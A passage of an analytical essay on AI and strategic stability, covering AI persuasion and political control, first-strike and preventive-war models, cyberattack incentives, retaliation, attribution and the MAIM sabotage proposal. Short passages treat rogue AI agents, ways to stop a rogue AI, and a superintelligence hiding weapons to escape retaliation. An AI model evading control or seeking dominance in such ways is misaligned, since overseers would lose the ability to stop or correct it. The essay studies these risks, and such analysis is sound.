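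The leader pays 1 to move from an even split to the safe level in both cases, so equal improvements cancel out in this range. But if the cost falls to 4x² for both sides, the rival can afford to move half the public, so even unanimous support is no longer safe and lasting control is impossible. If only the leader's persuasion became four times cheaper, reaching 60% would cost 0.25, and control would be much easier to keep.

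In the model, opinion also stays where a leader moves it. In the experiments, however, most of the change wore off within a year, so a leader would have to keep persuading people and a rival would keep getting chances to answer. AI can also bring people's views closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that chatbots reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least a month.

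Lasting control is more plausible for whoever runs the models or the channels through which people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if every user had equal access, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows that a developer can set such limits. A developer could also use this control for a worse purpose, especially if it supplied both the chatbot that persuades people and the assistant that is supposed to warn them.

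Open-weight models weaken that control, since anyone with a copy can make it argue for anything. But they don't come with an audience, so a company with hundreds of millions of users would still have an advantage. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. An actor that needs to persuade people only once is harder to counter. A party that won a close election with a late falsehood could use the powers of office to shut out its rivals, and voters who later changed their minds might have no way to remove it.

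## When equals have reason to strike first

A surprise attack on computers or armed forces may leave a rival unable to respond, whereas a rival can answer a persuasive message the next day. Two holders of the same AI model could therefore each have a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war.

### Fear of the other side's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling compared this situation to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar downstairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot out of fear that the other is about to, and each becomes more dangerous when he sees that the other is afraid. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could turn a small chance of attack between rational opponents into a large one.

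In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives an example in which peace is worth 1 to each side and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Both therefore do best if neither attacks. Schelling then adds a chance that each side attacks anyway, perhaps by mistake or because it secretly prefers war. Both sides know how large this chance is. If the other side plans to wait, the choices have these values:

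| Chance that each side attacks anyway | Value of planning to wait | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If each side has a 20% chance of attacking anyway, waiting is still better. Each can see that the other has reached the same conclusion, so neither has more to fear than the original 20%. Above 50%, attacking is better, both sides know it, and war is certain. Rational calculation therefore either leaves the risk unchanged or makes war certain. War can become certain even if only one side looks dangerous. If one has an 80% chance of attacking anyway and the other 20%, the safer side attacks in self-defense, and its opponent, expecting this, attacks too.

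Fear builds up gradually if the two sides act out of nervousness. Suppose each side starts with a 5% chance of shooting and adds 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point of the other's chance. Both then end up at 25%.

The threshold falls as surprise becomes more valuable. If a surprise attack were worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, a chance of just over 10% would be enough to start a war. Schelling concludes that a side may benefit from giving up its own ability to attack by surprise, or even from paying for its opponent's alarm system, because an opponent with a good alarm has less reason to attack out of fear.

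When many actors hold a capability, destroying one rival does little to make the attacker safer. If 50 rivals each have an independent 2% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Destroying one of them lowers this only to 63%, and gives the other 49 a reason to fear the attacker. Preemption makes more sense against a rival that looks unusually dangerous, or when an attack takes so few resources that it can be launched against every rival at once.

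### When no peaceful division holds

Schelling's example leaves out bargaining. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a division of the stakes that both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked when rivals would fail to keep to such a division.

Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 1, and that A gets a share x. A's chance of winning a war is p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. The costs of war are c_A and c_B. A can expect p_f − c_A from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if x is at least that large. B wins with probability 1 − p_s if it strikes first, so it will keep the peace only if 1 − x is at least 1 − p_s − c_B. This means that x can be no larger than p_s + c_B. No value of x satisfies both sides if:

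p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

In other words, no peaceful division holds when the first-strike advantage exceeds the combined costs of war.

| A's chance if it strikes first / second | Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

In the second row, any share for A between 0.40 and 0.60 keeps the peace, but in the first row no share does. Both sides there would still prefer an even split, which gives each 0.50, to a war that either was equally likely to start, which gives each 0.35 on average. But whichever side broke the agreement by striking first could expect 0.55, and neither can trust the other not to strike.

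The last row is the most worrying for AI. If software agents replaced soldiers and each side lost little by fighting, a first-strike advantage too small to matter today could rule out peace. When neither side gains by going first, some division is always better for both than war, although smaller losses narrow the range of such divisions. Retaliation adds to the attacker's losses, so the prospect of severe retaliation widens the range again.

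A defensive advantage doesn't guarantee peace either. In the earlier example where each dollar of defense counted for two, whichever side attacked by surprise still won 67% of the time. With costs of 0.15 each, no peaceful division would satisfy both sides.

Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish a betrayal later, but the gunslingers lack this deterrent because the betrayed one would be dead. Most holders of AI would survive a cyberattack, so the comparison applies to them only when the attack comes close to destroying the victim.

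Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many real wars. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. Striking first became a military concern only late in the crisis, and it had political disadvantages. Fearon thinks that a first-strike advantage usually makes war more likely by narrowing the range of possible agreements, which makes any other dispute harder to settle. The years of peace before 1914 are less reassuring about AI, because models change within months and rivals may never get used to a particular set of capabilities.

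Secrecy can make a narrow range of acceptable settlements even harder to find. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. If a holder of AI capabilities knows of an unpatched flaw in a rival's network, it has the same problem, because proving the flaw exists would let the rival fix it.

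### War to avoid a decline

A side that gains nothing from surprise may still attack if it expects to grow weaker. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces such preventive wars to promises that nobody can enforce. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, since that might prevent an attack now, but it will have a reason to break the promise once it is stronger.

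Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. Having all of it forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The winner of a war gets all of it from then on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period, which adds up to 1 after discounting.

A side with a 50% chance of winning can expect 5 − 1 = 4 from war now. Suppose its chance will fall to 20% in the next period and stay there. To keep the peace, its rival can offer at most everything in the current period, which is worth 1. After that the rival sets the terms and will offer only what the declining side could then expect from war, which is 2 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the declining side, so it prefers war, which is worth 4.

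If this side's chance of winning will fall only to 45%, war in the next period would be worth 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, or 3.15 today. Peace can then be worth as much as 4.15, which is more than the 4.0 from striking now, so this side waits. It has reason to strike first only if its chance will fall below about 43%.

War can start this way even if neither side misjudges the other. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer it to war. As Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may not even expect its rival to attack. Germany and Austria worried before 1914 that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back, but nobody could have made it keep its word.

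A generous rival would not solve the problem in the first example. Once its chance of winning reached 80%, it could get 0.7 per period by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep any promise that left it less. The weaker side would then get at most 0.3 per period, so peace would be worth at most 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 to it, less than the 4.0 it expects from war.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 50% to 20% happened in six steps of five percentage points, war would not be worthwhile at any step. Powell shows that, in general, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by not fighting. Preemptive war also fits this condition, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

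### What could shift power among equals

Holders don't have this motive as long as they stay equal, but the spread of a model can itself shift power suddenly. A holder with a restricted model might have an 80% chance of winning now but expect rivals to become its equals when a similar model is released. In the example above, war now is worth 7.0 to this holder and peace is worth at most 4.6, so it has a reason to attack before the release, even if power would be balanced afterward.

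Computing power tends to change more slowly because data centers take a long time to build, and they are hard to hide. But it raises another difficulty, because rivals may have to bargain over the source of their strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a jump in one side's chance of winning. In Powell's version, the jump has to be fairly large, at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Rivals can transfer chips in small batches, so a deal over chips could probably avoid such a jump.

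The danger is greater when one holder can secretly improve its copy of a shared model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the gap in capabilities matters more than who first reaches a particular level. A small lead could widen rapidly once one group automates AI research. A rival that can't tell whether this has happened may act on suspicion.

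Many cyberattacks work only until someone fixes the flaw they exploit, and using one may reveal the flaw. If a holder knows of ten flaws in a rival's systems and the rival fixes a fifth of those remaining each month, about five are left after three months. Two equal holders lose their attacks at the same rate, so neither falls behind, but each has a reason to use its attacks while they still work. A holder with many enemies has to choose where to use each attack, since using it against one may alert the others to the flaw. This discourages minor attacks and favors a single large one that hits every target before anyone can issue a fix.

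There are already proposals to make preventive sabotage a policy. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists possible targets, from data centers and chip factories to researchers, and mentions that AI companies might even attack their commercial rivals. An attacker may try an attack that costs very little even if its chance of success is tiny.

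Mueller also gives a reason a state that is behind might not attack. China could let the United States develop advanced AI first, steal the results and try to make better use of them. Sabotage would destroy what China hoped to copy. Open-weight models make it even easier to follow, because the followers don't need to steal anything.

### What a cyberattack can win

In Fearon's and Powell's models, war settles the dispute permanently, which most cyberattacks do not do. In the preventive-war example, a side that has an even share and takes everything forever gains an extra 5, before subtracting what it loses in the fighting. If the victim recovers after one period, the attacker gains only an extra 0.5. An attack with such short-lived effects is worthwhile only if the attacker loses very little by launching it, and it would not stop a rival from growing stronger afterwards.

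Some gains do last, such as stolen money or secrets. An attack could also be decisive if it prevented the victim from responding. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, told a Senate committee that AI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim completely unable to retaliate in kind. He was describing a possible result of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people, not an existing weapon.

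*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have so far mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. The main limit was a shortage of human experts, which AI could relieve, so future attacks may not be as limited as past ones. But more experts would not necessarily make the damage permanent, and the break-ins of October 2026 did not disable any country.

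A cyberattack might matter most as an opening for conventional forces. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a state could gain a large advantage, at least for a short time, if it could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications. But if both sides could break into each other's systems, Fearon thinks this could be a mild force for peace, because a commander who suspects that the enemy has tampered with the army's software can't be sure that a complicated attack will work.

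Fearon also guesses that AI would favor defense in conventional war once more than one state had it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would expose them. This argument does not apply to a contest fought entirely on computer networks, so the same two rivals could face a defensive advantage on land and an offensive one online.

### Telling an attack from spying

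Stealing information from a network often requires the same access as destroying the network. A defender that finds an intruder in a power company's computers may therefore not know whether it has found a spy or the start of an attack. In Schelling's example, a defender that put the chance of an attack at 10% would wait, and one that put it at 60% would strike first. During a crisis, finding such an intruder could raise a defender's estimate from 10% to 60%.

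Breaking into a rival's network to learn its intentions can make matters worse, because the rival may see the intrusion as preparation for an attack. Fearon adds that when a system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy caused the failure. Scholars call such a situation crisis instability, meaning that the crisis itself gives each side a reason to strike first.

AI models might help defenders investigate intrusions better and recognize what an intruder was doing, for example by showing that it had copied files and left the control systems alone. But the intruder could still return to cause damage, and defenders would not know whether it planned to.

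### Whether more offensive advantage is always worse

Bressler and colleagues dispute the idea, suggested by these arguments, that the world becomes steadily more dangerous as attacking gets easier. In their model, the combined welfare of two states is highest when defense is much stronger than offense. It falls as offense gains strength, reaches its lowest point somewhere in the middle, and partly recovers when offense is much stronger.

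As attacking becomes easier, each state must spend more on arms to deter an attack. This spending can become so burdensome that war looks better than continued peace. Germany raised military spending from 1% of its national product in 1933 to 20% in 1938, and the head of the army's administrative office warned that completing the arms program without going to war would have dire economic consequences. Japan's ruler Hideyoshi still had a huge and expensive army after unifying the country in 1590, and he sent it to invade Korea two years later.

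Once offense has the advantage and war is likely anyway, welfare rises again for two reasons. Wars become shorter because attackers break through instead of getting stuck, and states spend less on arms because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger force. With the contest success function that Bressler and colleagues use, adding 10% to an attacker's forces raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4% when neither side has an advantage, but only from 90% to 90.8% when offense has a nine-to-one advantage.

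Bressler and colleagues argue that a quick war can cost less than an endless arms race or a long war between evenly matched armies, though they do not deny that offensive advantage causes wars. Much of the benefit comes after the war, when the winner no longer needs an army because its only rival is gone. But a holder that defeats one of a hundred rivals must still guard against the other 99. Even a holder with only one enemy must keep spending on security if that enemy survives a cyberattack and rebuilds.

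The model also has two identical states and adds their welfare together, so a gain for the winner can offset the elimination of the loser. Bressler and colleagues themselves warn that strong defense is still best, and that leaders have often expected quick victories and instead fought for years, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

Even a strong offensive advantage does not make war inevitable in the model. When peace is attractive enough, each state attacks only if it expects the other to attack, as in Jervis's stag hunt. Fearon thinks two states could solve this problem by talking, but this would be much harder for many holders of AI capabilities, some of them anonymous. Attacking is never worthwhile if the losses from war would exceed the gains from even a certain victory. Bressler and colleagues call this the "Pyrrhic victory" condition, and the prospect of retaliation could satisfy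 it.

### The case that first-mover gains are overstated

Another objection is that advanced AI would not give its first user a large enough advantage to justify an attack. Weisiger (2025) makes this argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Military opponents learn to be unpredictable, which limits what even a perfect intelligence can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, nobody can do better than break even on average against an opponent who chooses at random.

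Weisiger points out that Germany's brilliant defeat of France in 1940 was also a gamble. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. AI might have found the best gamble available without removing the risk. A new military system might also have blind spots, which opponents would try to find and exploit.

Weisiger accepts that AI could act much faster than people, but expects opponents to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that gave one army a large advantage would become the enemy's main target, so the army would have to keep replacing its losses. Winning battles would not guarantee political control either, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

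Weisiger considers cyber conflict the area where AI is most likely to far outperform people, but notes that even Russia's war in Ukraine has not produced a cyberattack that disabled a whole society. Protections against human hackers would also limit AI, and some important systems have no connection to outside networks. The events of 2026 weaken part of this argument, because an open model broke six Firefox releases in a row despite protections that had held up well against human hackers. Those events do not show that AI can reach a disconnected system, or that a victim with good backups would stay disabled.

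The argument is strongest for modern armies, which have reserves and experience of adapting under attack. It applies less well to a hospital or a small company, which could suffer permanent harm before it had time to adapt. It also mainly concerns being the first to have a technology, rather than the first to attack. If getting advanced AI first brings only modest gains, power shifts less when a rival gets it, so a state has less reason for preventive war. But when two sides have equal capabilities, either could still gain from a surprise attack.

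Weisiger's reassurance also depends on whether leaders agree with it. Mueller argues that their beliefs about AI will matter more than its actual power, which fits Van Evera's finding that war followed the perceived balance more closely than the real one. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could make preventive attacks less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals. This could calm fears about American intentions, but in Powell's model a rising state has a reason to break its promises even when everyone fully understands its intentions. Fearon suggests a more reliable solution, in which the rising side gives up some of its new strength, as states once did by letting rivals make matching gains. Sharing a new model with rivals might serve the same purpose if they could also run it on a similar scale.

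Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, draws a dilemma from RAND's research on preventive attack. To prepare for AI, officials need to know how much it could change the world, but those who expect large changes may also be more willing to attack a rival that is building it.

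## Whether retaliation can survive a first strike

Two equal rivals have much less reason to strike first if each knows the other could still hit back hard. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have defended its cities, yet they never fought a total war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider nuclear deterrence central to avoiding one.

### What retaliation needs

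Retaliation deters an attack only if some of the victim's forces survive, the victim can tell who attacked, the attacker believes the victim would retaliate, and the retaliation threatens something the attacker cares about.

Multiplying the chances of survival, identification and retaliation by the harm that retaliation would do gives the punishment an attacker can expect. Here are two invented cases in which a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker:

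| | Forces survive | Victim identifies attacker | Victim retaliates | Harm to attacker | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear attack** | 99% | 99% | 50% | 1,000 | 490 |
| **Cyberattack** | 80% | 50% | 50% | 30 | 6 |

The nuclear threat works even though the victim might not carry it out, because retaliation would do so much harm that even a 1% chance of it would cancel the attacker's gain. The threat against the cyberattacker fails because a 20% chance of losing 30 is an expected loss of 6, which is less than the attacker gains.

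A secure ability to retaliate can also protect a weaker state. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two national security specialists, Winter-Levy says that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still can't push Russia too far on matters such as its territory or its government's survival, because Russia could threaten nuclear escalation. If retaliation with AI worked equally well, those with AI capabilities would not need to keep them exactly equal to be safe from one another.

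### Copies survive, but data centers may not

A model's weights are a file, so a holder can keep copies in several countries or on a disconnected drive in a safe. Destroying every copy would be very hard. In a RAND paper, Vermeer assesses ways to stop a rogue AI. One is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a wide area. Its effect would be highly uncertain because some equipment is better shielded than the rest. Shutting down the internet would probably not work fully either, because data can take many alternative routes.

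IAPS is more confident about the pulse and suggests that a few explosions could set a country's AI development back by years. Both assessments could be right, since copies of a model might survive an attack that ruined the power grid and the data centers needed to run it.

Data centers are large, visible and easy to damage. During Iran's attacks at the start of March 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon (Fortune, 2026). The attacks damaged buildings and cut power. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, and that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

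Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that destroying some of the cooling units can take a data center fully offline, so an attacker doesn't have to hit the computers. The connections between data centers are vulnerable too. Kahn notes that 17 undersea cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

A holder could prepare a cyberattack in advance and store it on a few disconnected laptops, so that retaliating would take little computing power. But a cyberweapon needs constant updating as the rival fixes flaws, unlike a missile, which can wait in its silo for years. After a first strike, the holder may have no data center left to do that updating.

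### How many sites are enough

Suppose a surprise attack has a 90% chance of destroying each of a holder's sites, and one surviving site is enough to retaliate. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all n sites is 0.9^n, which is 35% for ten sites and about 0.003% for a hundred. Spreading across many sites therefore makes retaliation very secure, even though the attack would probably destroy about 90% of them.

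The losses may not be independent, however. If all the sites run the same model, a single flaw might let an attacker disable every one of them. Let q be the chance that the attacker has such a flaw. The chance of losing everything is then:

q + (1 − q) × 0.9^n

| Number of sites | All lost, no shared flaw | All lost, 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 38% |
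| 100 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 5% |

If q is the probability that a shared flaw lets one attack destroy every site, adding more sites with the same flaw cannot bring the risk of losing everything below q. If q were 40%, a holder with a hundred identical sites would be more likely to lose everything than a holder with ten sites that had no flaw in common. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 showed how a fault in one shared component can make many backups useless.

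The Gulf strikes exposed a physical version of this problem. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones, so that if a fire or power cut stops one, the others can take over. Accidents rarely stop several zones at once, but an enemy can easily do so by choosing its targets. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, causing standard recovery plans to fail.

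Wide access to the same model probably raises q. An attacker can search its own copy for flaws for as long as it likes, without the victim noticing. The victim may work out the flaw and use it in return, but the attacker can fix its own systems before it strikes.

Using different models lowers the risk of losing every site to a single flaw. If a holder runs one model at 50 sites and another at the other 50, and each model has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing everything falls from 5% to about 0.3%. The flaws might not be independent, though, especially if one model learned from the outputs of the other. A holder may also have to accept a weaker second model.

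One surviving site may not be enough to retaliate. If retaliation needs ten of the hundred sites, the attacker has a 45% chance of preventing it even if the sites share no flaw. AI used for defense or for running an economy would need far more computing power than a single act of retaliation, so a holder might keep its ability to retaliate and still lose most of what it wanted to protect.

### Finding and punishing the attacker

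A nuclear missile can usually be traced to whoever launched it. But Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that a swarm of autonomous agents might have no clear operator. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

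The problem grows with the number of holders. If an investigation implicates the real attacker 95% of the time and any particular innocent holder 1% of the time, then with ten equally likely suspects, an implicated holder has about a 91% chance of being guilty. With a thousand suspects, the investigation would implicate about ten innocent holders, and the chance of guilt would fall to about 9%. A victim that retaliated on this evidence would usually punish an innocent holder. A third party could also start a war between two rivals by framing one for an attack on the other.

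Investigators can normally rule out most suspects, because few holders of a model have the computing power for a very large attack, and many would have no motive. But when the same model is widely distributed, investigators lose one useful clue, which is the attack's sophistication. That would narrow the list to two if only two states could carry out such an attack, but it doesn't help identify the attacker when everyone can download the model that planned it.

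Identifying the attacker is not enough if the victim then prefers to do nothing. The United States has tried to make its threat to retaliate credible by warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said precisely what would trigger retaliation. The absence of such an attack is consistent with deterrence, but rivals may also have lacked the ability or a good enough reason to try.

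A nuclear threat is much less believable as a response to smaller attacks. No government would destroy a city because criminals had shut down a hospital, and the hospital can't retaliate itself. A holder facing hundreds of equal rivals may also find that punishing one uses up attacks it needs to deter the rest. But the others may become more cautious when they see it retaliate.

Deterrence by retaliation also requires a target. States have cities, armies and governments to lose, but an anonymous group with an open-weight model may have only some rented computers. Retaliation also cannot deter a person who is willing to die.

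### The attacker's dilemma

Richard Bejtlich, a security writer, argued in 2009 that an intruder has to avoid every mistake that might reveal it, while the defender needs to notice only one, and that bigger intrusions are more likely to be noticed. This reverses the common saying in computer security that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. If detection is likely and penalties are severe, attacking may be a bad choice even when breaking in is easy. This "attacker's dilemma" would help explain why people within a well-run country mostly don't rob each other, although many of them could.

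A simple calculation supports part of the argument. Suppose each target is worth 1 to the attacker and carries an independent 2% chance that someone traces the attack. If someone does, the penalty is 100, regardless of the number of targets.

| Targets | Chance that someone traces the attack | Gain minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −1 |
| 50 | 64% | −14 |
| 100 | 87% | 13 |
| 200 | 98% | 102 |

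An attacker loses by attacking one or 50 targets but gains by attacking 100 or 200, because the chance of detection can't rise above 100% while the gain keeps growing. A penalty of 1,000 would make any attack on fewer than about 1,000 targets a net loss, but the attacker would still gain from an even larger attack. A fixed penalty therefore deters small and medium attacks but leaves an incentive for enormous ones, which might also destroy whoever was supposed to impose the penalty. Detection helps most if it comes early enough to stop the attack partway through.

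Plans have also been hard to keep secret because they involve many people. If each of 100 conspirators has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, there is a 63% chance that someone will. If AI agents did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would be about 5%. Agents might leave more records than people do, but the attacker would control most of them.

A more basic objection is that the attacker's dilemma may not constrain a superintelligence, meaning an AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The dilemma assumes that victims can survive an attack, punish the attacker, and monitor the places where an attacker might build weapons. A superintelligent system could perhaps hide factories underground or in space and invent weapons that nobody was watching for. If it kept backups of everything it valued, the threat of retaliation would do little to deter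 it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models the decision to strike first. In its model of a nuclear standoff, the threshold for striking first rises in proportion to the destruction that war would cause, and a credible second strike raises it further. In its model of a race to build AGI, the expected harm from a disaster has no effect on the threshold. This follows from the assumption that the first to succeed would dominate its rival in every domain, leaving the rival nothing to retaliate with.

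In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr considers such a sudden leap unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Rivals would have time to respond because new discoveries would still need testing and new weapons would still need factories.

If several holders had superintelligent systems, the ability to hide things would help the target of an attack as well as the attacker. A holder that could conceal a weapons factory could conceal a retaliatory force just as well, and an attacker that couldn't find the force couldn't be sure of destroying it. The objection is therefore most worrying when one holder gets superintelligence well before the others, or when everyone has the same model but only one holder has thought of the new weapon.

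### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which relies on AI projects being so easy to sabotage that no state would try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers.

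The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. But Mazarr objects that the Cold War was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch one. Partial survival also weakens MAIM. An attack that destroys 90% of a hundred data centers leaves ten running, which helps a victim that wants to retaliate but hinders a saboteur that wants to stop a project.

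Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. In their view, this answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's objections. Saboteurs don't need forces that can survive a first strike, because they act before the rival is ready. They also don't need to be identified, because a developer may hold back if it expects someone to sabotage its work.

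Critics also doubt that a saboteur would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. In their commentary, Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

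Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can set at least one useful limit, on large fleets of AI systems that carry out AI research without people. They expect that such fleets would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and interfere. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger, and that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This last reply is only partly convincing, because a policy of attacking on suspicion gives states more ways to act on a mistake.

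Even a well-timed attack might fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it, because developers could restore a saved version of a model or move to other data centers. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, also draws on tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other. The sabotage slowed both sides, but in the games the essay describes, even missile strikes did not stop AI development. Such games show what players find plausible, which may differ from what would happen.

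Rehman and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if sabotage usually worked. A state whose project is sabotaged loses only the project, which it would also lose by giving up. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and that sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. Trying is then worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the state tries. To deter it, its rivals would have to follow successful sabotage with a punishment that sets the state back by more than 25. MIRI warns that this would mean threatening targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war.

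Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also consider today's projects very exposed, since the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers deterrence promising, warns that if developers learned to block cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

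Delaney returned to the subject for IAPS later in 2025 and estimated how likely the proposal was to work, taking China as the state that is behind. Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, China has a 60% chance of carrying out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States then has a 60% chance of backing down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These probabilities are one analyst's judgments, but readers can use them to find where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks the United States would almost certainly fight back would get a much lower result.

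MAIM is least suited to a world in which capable AI is already widespread. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see inside the projects and sabotage them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, terrorists and criminals can get the model, and nobody can sabotage thousands of copies on private computers. Hendrycks and colleagues limit MAIM to rational states and call for separate measures to keep advanced chips and weights away from everyone else. MAIM might still stop a few large projects from pulling far ahead of the rest.

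Some critics would rather make AI systems harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) argues that the United States should deter attacks by making its AI industry resilient enough to survive them, and Mazarr recommends something similar. This conflicts directly with MAIM, whose supporters, IAPS notes, might put data centers in remote places and deliberately forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could sabotage them with less loss of life. But a data center that is easy to sabotage is also easy to destroy in a surprise attack, so a state that did this could not count on its AI for retaliation.

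### Whether AI threatens nuclear retaliation

States with nuclear weapons could still retaliate even if an attack destroyed all their AI. Nuclear retaliation would fail only if AI also helped the attacker find and destroy the weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down the surviving missiles.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI could reliably enable a first strike that prevents retaliation. Missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment. If a rival had ten at sea and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one survived. Mobile missile launchers on land can move at night, hide in tunnels or under nets, and mix with decoys. These countermeasures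 are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

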